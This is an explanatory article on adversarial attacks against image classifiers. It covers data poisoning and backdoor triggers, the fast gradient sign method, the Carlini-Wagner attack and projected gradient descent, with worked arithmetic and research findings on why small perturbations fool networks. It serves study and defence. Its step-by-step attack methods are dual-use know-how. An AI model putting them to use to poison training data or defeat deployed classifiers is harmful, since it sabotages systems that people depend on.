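# Data poisoning and adversarial perturbation of neural networks: how the attacks work and why small changes are hard to detect

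## Background: classifiers, perturbations and what an attacker can change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker can alter an input just before a trained model classifies it, or alter the examples used to train a model. Either change can be too small for a person to notice. Most of the research concerns images, partly because they are easy to change by small amounts. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can apply calculus to them directly. Text has no such intermediate values between words, and results on images do not automatically apply to it.

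### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents an image as three grids of whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), one each for red, green and blue. An 800 by 600 pixel photograph is therefore a list of 1,440,000 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score.

The simplest classifier is a linear one. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with a four-pixel greyscale image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds the products and the bias, and chooses the class with the highest sum. For dog the sum is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. Cat comes to −96.8 and ship to 60.75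 (the slide has 61.95, which omits ship's bias of −1.2), so the classifier labels the image dog. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them. Its last layer is usually still a linear classifier, but it takes the network's internal representation of the image as input instead of raw pixels. Researchers call the space of those representations feature space.

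Raw scores can be of any size, so classifiers commonly turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In another of the Stanford examples, a picture of a cat scores 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly answers car. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class, here −ln 0.13 = 2.04. A perfect answer has a loss of 0, and giving all three classes equal probability has a loss of about 1.10, so the classifier does worse on this picture than if it had treated the classes as equally likely.

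The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that someone might adjust. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that quantity increases. In the cat example, the slope is about 0.87 for the car score and −0.87 for the cat score, so raising the cat score by 0.1 lowers the loss by a little under 0.09. Applying the chain rule backward through the network gives a slope for every weight and every pixel. Pardo (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples* that these slopes together give the direction in which the loss grows fastest.

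Training uses the slopes for the weights in a procedure called gradient descent, which computes the loss on labelled examples, moves each weight a small step against its slope, and repeats. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, η the step size and ∇L the gradient. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is used on new images. An attacker can then use the same method in reverse, holding the weights fixed and moving the pixels up the slope of the loss until the model's answer changes. Good test results are weak evidence that a model can resist this, because the test images are much like the training images. Mądry and Kolter stress in *Adversarial Robustness* that the data a model meets in use differ from its training data even when nobody is attacking it.

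### Attacks during use and attacks during training

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model misclassify it while people still see the original content. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation added to it, the attacker wants a δ for which the model labels x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. The attack does not change the model. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. This changes the model's weights, so it can affect the model's output even on unaltered inputs.

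Poisoning is also the harder calculation. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

max over δ of L(clean test data; θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(clean training data + poison; θ)

The inner problem is ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison that makes the trained model err most. Every change to δ also changes θ\*, so an exact solution would require retraining the model for each candidate poison, and practical attacks have to approximate it.

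Poisoning attacks have different goals. In a targeted attack on a road-sign classifier, the attacker wants one specific mistake, such as having a particular unaltered photograph of a stop sign classified as a speed limit, while the model handles nearly everything else normally. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to respond to a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and classifies any sign carrying it as a speed limit. Vassilev and colleagues note that only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to present the trigger. A poisoner may also want the model to do badly on everything. Names for this include indiscriminate, availability and generalisation attacks. Such attacks are not always malicious. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) treats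 them as a way for owners to make their pictures useless to anyone who trains on them without permission.

An attacker's options depend on how the victim trains its model. Many developers collect data from the web to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune one (adapt an existing model with new examples), which exposes them to all of these attacks. A customer who outsources all of the training is exposed mainly to backdoors. Cinà and colleagues point out that such a customer can still measure the delivered model's accuracy. A generally damaged model would fail that check, but a backdoored one can pass because it errs only when the trigger is present.

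An attacker who can also set labels can mislabel training examples without changing the images, which is called label flipping. A clean-label poison is a poisoned training example whose label looks correct to a person. It is often realistic to assume that an attacker can't set labels. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can submit files to a shared threat database, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

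### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has access to the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case, and a defence that well-informed attackers can defeat is not secure.

A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters and has two main options. The attacker can query the model and use its outputs to infer which changes help; according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can build or download a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Most black-box poisoning uses a surrogate. A black-box attacker still usually knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that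 anyone who attacks a classifier of animals already knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

An attacker of a trained model may want any wrong class or a specific one. Suppose the correct class for the four-pixel image above is dog. An attacker who will accept any error has to close the 377-point gap between dog and ship, the class with the next-highest score. An attacker who needs the answer cat has to close a gap of 535 points. Both attacks use gradients in the same way and differ only in which score they push up. The terminology can be confusing because many authors call the chosen-class version "targeted", while poisoning researchers use the same word for an attack on a chosen *input*. Biggio and Roli avoid this ambiguity by describing separately which samples an attack affects and which error it produces.

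How often real attackers use this mathematics is less certain. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used an optimisation method.

### Pixel norms and perturbation budgets

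A pixel norm, or Lp norm, measures the size of a perturbation. Three are common: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Two changes to the four-pixel image show how these norms can give conflicting results.

| Change to (56, 231, 24, 2) | Result | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
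| Brighten the third pixel by 16 | (56, 231, 40, 2) | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Brighten every pixel by 8 | (64, 239, 32, 10) | 4 | 16 | 8 |

The two changes are equally large under L2. The second is four times as large as the first under L0, and half as large under L∞. The choice of norm also affects what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli describe attacks under L2 and L∞ limits as a faint blur over the whole picture, whereas attacks that strongly alter only a few pixels look like scattered grains of salt and pepper.

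The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker allows. Under L∞, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. Software often rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, so papers write budgets as fractions. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, means 8 of 255 brightness steps. The second change in the table fits that budget and the first does not. A change of 8 steps is hard to see on one pixel, but the attacker may change every value by that much at once, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. L2 budgets need more care because the same change to every value has a greater L2 length in a larger image. A change of 8 steps to every value has an L2 length of 16 on four pixels, about 443 on the 32-by-32 colour image and 9,600 on the 800-by-600 photograph.

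An attacker who can change an input by up to a fixed amount has every reason to use the full amount and make the wrong answer as confident as possible. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that attackers always want the smallest change that works. That smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but to test a model against stronger attacks, they recommend plotting its accuracy as the maximum allowed change increases. In one such test, they got the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which recognises 28 kinds of object, to classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. The changes became barely visible only when their L2 size exceeded roughly 150 to 200.

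Some attacks instead use stickers or other patches, which stay visible and cover a small area but can change it by any amount. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs, and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. The attacker counts on people taking them for graffiti or ordinary glasses. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the standard definition, which limits the norm of δ, does not cover such patches. A defence that works within a budget of 8/255 may therefore not work against stickers.

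### Three meanings of "hard to detect"

Researchers often limit the norm of a perturbation to keep it invisible, then describe the result as imperceptible. But "hard to detect" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Hard to detect" can mean that a person does not notice the change. Testing this requires human participants and stated viewing conditions, because a change is much more likely to go unnoticed in a glance at one image than in a side-by-side comparison with the original. The definition of an adversarial example is less strict. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the input resemble a valid one to a human, so a visibly grainy image of a dog can still meet the definition. A person reviewing poisoned training data can check the label as well as the picture.

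It can mean that the altered image scores high on a similarity metric, a formula or model that rates how alike two images are. Pixel norms are often used for this, as are measures such as SSIM and LPIPS, which were designed to follow human judgement more closely. Norms can differ completely from human judgement. For example, a slight camera shift changes every pixel, but a viewer still sees the same cat (Stanford CS231n).

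"Hard to detect" can also mean that an automatic detector, a system that tries to flag or reject altered inputs or training examples, does not flag the change. A detector may examine a network's internal representations, so it can in principle catch changes that no person would see, but it can also miss changes that would be obvious to anyone. How hard poisoning is to detect depends largely on the attacker's aim. Vassilev and colleagues note that general damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, though only after training is over. A backdoor barely changes those figures.

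### History before deep networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the subject back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but most accounts start with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. The spammer disguises words that count against the message and adds words typical of legitimate mail. Poisoning followed in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, but it was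 suited to linear models. Biggio and Roli recall asking what would happen if the attack followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier itself, and in the same year Biggio and colleagues did this to evade support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently reached a similar method for deep networks while trying to find out what those networks had learned. They had expected that only obvious changes, to the background or the shape of the object, would alter a label, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

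## The panda read as a gibbon: why tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. Solving this exactly for a deep network is hard, so they solved an easier problem:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

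The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is high unless the network assigns the label l, and the constant c sets their relative weight. The researchers used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and tried different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced the wrong label. AlexNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled randomly chosen pictures as ostriches after an average change of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

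Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images perturbed for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the figures were 43% and 2.7%. The perturbations therefore could not be just quirks of one training run.

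Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real numbers would almost never hit, although there is one arbitrarily close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change, and the limits for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. Such large upper limits allow for adversarial examples but don't show that any exist.

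In their tests, a plain linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062 before it got every digit wrong, about the same as two networks with hidden layers, which needed 0.058 and 0.065. If deep networks were easy to fool because of their complexity, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers favour components that behave almost linearly, since these are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can approximate its loss J with a straight-line formula:

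J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ

Here η is the perturbation (δ above) and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes for the pixels. The dot means that the attacker multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds the results. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately. A pixel with slope g raises the loss most if it moves by the full ε in the direction of g's sign, which adds ε|g|. The best perturbation is therefore

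η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the fast gradient sign method. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. The changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) = 0.071. Changing the third pixel adds little to the loss, but it doesn't make the perturbation any larger under the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. The perturbation covers the whole image and looks like static. The method needs only one gradient calculation, while L-BFGS needs many.

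In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a panda, using GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is about one brightness step, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The photograph still looked like a panda, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon.

### Why random noise of the same size is harmless

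The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier with weights w, which gives an image x the score w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If the image has n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker can set η = ε · sign(w) and raise the score by εmn. This change can grow with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 1/255, so that each change moves the score by about 0.00004. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the total is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random and independent, most of the contributions cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, which here is about 388. That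 gives 388 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one, although both have the same L2 and L∞ norms.

Suppose this score is the gap between two classes, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of 99%. The aligned perturbation would reduce that to about 21%, while the random one would leave it at 99%.

Small changes add up to little when an image has few pixels. In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, changing every pixel by 8 brightness steps can lower the dog score by at most 8 × (1.5 + 1.3 + 2.1 + 0) = 39.2, about a tenth of the gap to the next class. The argument assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow. If training halved every weight whenever the number of pixels doubled, the aligned total would not grow.

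The same cancellation makes training on random noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on adversarial examples cut the rate to 17.9%.

### Error rates and visible budgets

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

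| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are much larger than the panda's. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of 255 brightness steps, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and people can still easily read the altered digits. But the MNIST error rates are not evidence about changes people don't notice. The CIFAR-10 budget does not convert directly into brightness steps, because preprocessing rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

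### How well the linear explanation holds up

Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε, the size of the perturbation, on an image of a single digit. The class scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the same wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. The direction of the perturbation mattered far more than the exact point it reached. If adversarial examples were scattered like rational numbers, a slightly larger or smaller step should often have missed them.

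This also suggests why perturbations transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one often causes errors in another. When a linear softmax classifier and a maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the maxout network was compared with an RBF network, which is much less linear.

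They tested two other ideas. If adversarial examples came from the peculiarities of individual networks, averaging should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1%. A model trained to represent the images themselves, and not only their labels, might also resist perturbation, but the one they tried had an error rate of 97.5%. The RBF network was often wrong too, but it did better in that its confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to almost nothing on perturbed ones. Deeper RBF networks that resisted perturbation proved hard to train, which fits the idea that ease of training and vulnerability have a common source.

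Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. In a linear model, a single gradient step is the best attack within an L∞ limit. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note that attacks on real networks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, so curvature must matter too. They also cite Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data. Salvatore and colleagues see no consensus on the cause more than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered.

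### Useful patterns that people do not see

The linear explanation also leaves open why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these patterns help to identify the class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but loses this agreement under attack. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

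Their main experiment used training images with wrong labels. They took each image, picked a class at random, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled a cat. They trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

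Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of ordinary visible features in the perturbations could produce a small amount of accuracy. Such leakage does not easily explain the result of a second version of the experiment, in which the new label depended on the old one in a fixed way, so that, for example, every dog might be relabelled as a frog. A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs frogs, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of real images correctly.

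Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer similarly. They argue that separately trained networks pick up the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters those features works on all of them. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The experiment shows that perturbations can carry information about classes, but some carry almost none. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, and their networks scored 62.0% and 33.4%. They then used a method from Preetum Nakkiran to make perturbations that fooled one network but not an ensemble of others trained in the same way. Networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such examples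 adversarial bugs, meaning that they exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.

These bugs are much more common at small perturbation budgets. Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network and measured how far each successful perturbation moved the ensemble's output. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the perturbations moved it less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, only 0.2% did. The non-robust features account therefore fits attacks at 8/255 much better than attacks at 1/255.

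Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether they are generally useful, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from classifiers trained on labels. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

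Another result from Crawford and colleagues supports the idea that robust and non-robust features are entangled. Ilyas and colleagues had also built training images meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on them produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They concluded that their network had still learned non-robust features from images designed to exclude them.

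### Interference between features

More recent explanations concern how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because only a few features are present in any one image, but each feature slightly affects the readings of others. These small effects can add up, just as small changes to pixels do. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 changes the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

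Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, called superposition, so the effect ran in both directions. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they couldn't control superposition directly. Their evidence there is indirect. A tool that separates a network's activity into individual features reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

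Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. They used small networks that had to represent many classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and calculated the best attack from the directions the classes occupied. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, attacks found by gradient methods had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

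The theory also gives a more specific reason for transfer, which is that separately trained networks can arrange their features in nearly the same way. When correlations in the training data forced this similarity, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

The fit is weaker in more realistic networks. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects that attacks had on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes had to share two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong penalties on large weights could restore the effect without a narrow layer. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and say that other causes may matter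 more in networks with spare capacity.

### High-dimensional space

Some theorists have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to the edge of any region that fills less than half the space. If images of each class were spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images, a small change to nearly any image could change the answer, whatever the classifier.

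Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked that assumption and found it fails. Real image classes occupy a tiny fraction of the space, and the fraction shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With their measurements, one leading theorem gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

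Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher resolution made attacks easier. They resized the same pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate networks at each size. For one adversarially trained network that identified vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell from about 6.6 brightness steps to 1.2, or about 5.5-fold. The linear explanation also predicts a fall, but with weights of constant size it would be 39-fold, matching the increase in the number of pixels. The researchers leave open whether geometry or network design is mainly responsible.

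Salvatore and colleagues propose that the dimensions that matter are those of the region a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of the class, and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions lay farther from random starting points.

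These correlations do not establish the cause, and the two measurements are not independent. A small change to an image is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the sampled images remain mostly the starting noise, which varies in every direction. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that raising a region's dimension from very low to the maximum cuts its squared distance from a random point from about 500 to 50. A budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model does not by itself show that an attacker could reach other classes. Even the most robust networks had class regions of about 250 dimensions, and most of the images sampled from them still looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in a few of the regions with the fewest dimensions.

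## Searching for the smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and stops, whether or not that step reaches a wrong answer. An attacker with more computing time can search properly, and can pose the search in two ways:

minimise ‖δ‖, provided that the model gives x + δ the label t

maximise L(x + δ, y), provided that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The result is a distance for each image. In the PGD attack, the attacker limits the perturbation to a budget ε and looks for the one that most raises the loss for the correct label y. The result is a success or failure for each image, and together these give the model's accuracy at that budget.

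The two kinds of search are closely related. If someone knew the exact distance from every image to the nearest altered version that the model misclassifies, the model's accuracy at any budget would be the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. Nobody can compute those distances exactly for a large network, so the attacks below are approximations. A success rate from the first kind of search means little unless the distances are reported with it, because an attacker with no limit can turn any picture into any other.

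### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took the first approach. They wanted to test defensive distillation, a defence that had apparently cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 length of the perturbation. The second measures how far the network still is from giving the label t:

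ℓ(x′) = max( highest score of any other class − score of t + κ, 0 )

This version comes from *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a guide to a software library of attacks and defences. Carlini and Wagner's formula differs only by the constant κ, which does not change the solution.

The earlier picture scored 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. If the attacker wants frog and κ = 0, ℓ starts at 5.1 + 1.7 = 6.8. It shrinks as the frog score approaches the highest other score and reaches 0 when the two are equal. After that, only the distance term matters, so the search moves the image as close to the original as it can while keeping the frog label.

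The scores in ℓ are logits, the network's raw outputs before softmax. When a network is very confident, softmax gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that small changes to the image hardly move it, and the slopes almost vanish. Defensive distillation makes this much worse. The defender trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one assigns, dividing the scores by a constant (the temperature) during training but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of the scores from 5.8 to 482. At that size, 32-bit arithmetic rounds most of the softmax slopes to zero. Attacks that follow those slopes stop at once, although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

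Even on ordinary networks, raw scores work better than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of ℓ on MNIST. One compared softmax probabilities and succeeded for 44% of randomly chosen targets, while the same formula with raw scores succeeded every time. They traced the difference to the constant c. The slope of the probability-based loss was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. The target class's raw score rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

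### Choosing c and κ

To see how c affects the attack, suppose ℓ starts at 6.8 and falls by 10 for each unit of distance d, so that the attack needs a distance of 0.68. The objective is d² + c(6.8 − 10d), which is lowest at d = 5c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at a distance of 0.5, where ℓ is still 1.8, so the attack fails. It succeeds with any c of at least 0.136.

A real attacker doesn't know this threshold and finds it by binary search. If c = 0.1 fails and c = 0.2 succeeds, the attacker tries 0.15. That succeeds, so the next try is 0.125, which fails, and then 0.1375, which succeeds. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 such rounds with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. In this simplified case a larger c would do no harm, but in a real network it makes the first steps improve the target score without regard to distance, and the search ends farther from the original. On MNIST, the attack rarely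 succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations.

The margin κ sets how far the target class's raw score must lead the next highest. With κ = 5, ℓ reaches 0 only when the lead is 5, which makes the target e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the runner-up. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an example made with κ = 0 is fragile, since another slight change may restore the original answer. A larger margin requires a larger perturbation but makes the example more likely to transfer to another network. When Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at about κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40.

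To keep the result a valid image, the attacker writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, searches over w, and then rounds every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time.

Their attack succeeded on every distilled network they tried, though distillation did force it to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60, or from about 1.5 to 2.8 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. They also built a version for the L∞ norm and wrote that it could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step. Their averages are slightly larger overall, at about one step for the easiest label, 1.5 for a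 random one and 2.6 for the least likely.

### DeepFool and sparse attacks

DeepFool, from 2015, also looks for a small L2 perturbation but accepts any wrong label. It treats the network as linear, so the shortest distance to another class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Because the network is not linear, DeepFool takes the shortest step, recalculates and repeats. It is fast, but on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner needed an average distance of only 0.17 for the easiest wrong label, compared with DeepFool's 0.85. Sparse attacks instead keep L0 small, changing few pixels by as much as they like. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) estimates how much each pair of pixels would help the target class and hurt the others, changes the best pair and repeats. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by allowing every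 pixel to change, then freezes the least useful ones. On MNIST it needed 16 pixels on average and JSMA at least 45, though people could see the changes. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour, and finds the pixel by repeated trial and selection instead of gradients.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

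1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: reset any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for any pixel outside the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

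Suppose an image has two pixels, (100, 150), with ε = 8 and α = 4. The allowed images form a square, with the first pixel between 92 and 108 and the second between 142 and 158. The random start is (103, 144), where the slope of the loss is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second, so the first step leads to (107, 140). The second value is below 142, so projection moves the image to (107, 142). If the loss curves so that both slopes are now positive, the next step leads to (111, 146), which projects to (108, 146). The second pixel's value fell and then rose, which could not happen in a single large step from the original, because that step would go straight to a corner of the square.

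Under an L2 budget, the allowed region is a disc, and projection shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. If the budget is 10 and a step produces δ = (9, −12), whose length is 15, the projected perturbation is (6, −8).

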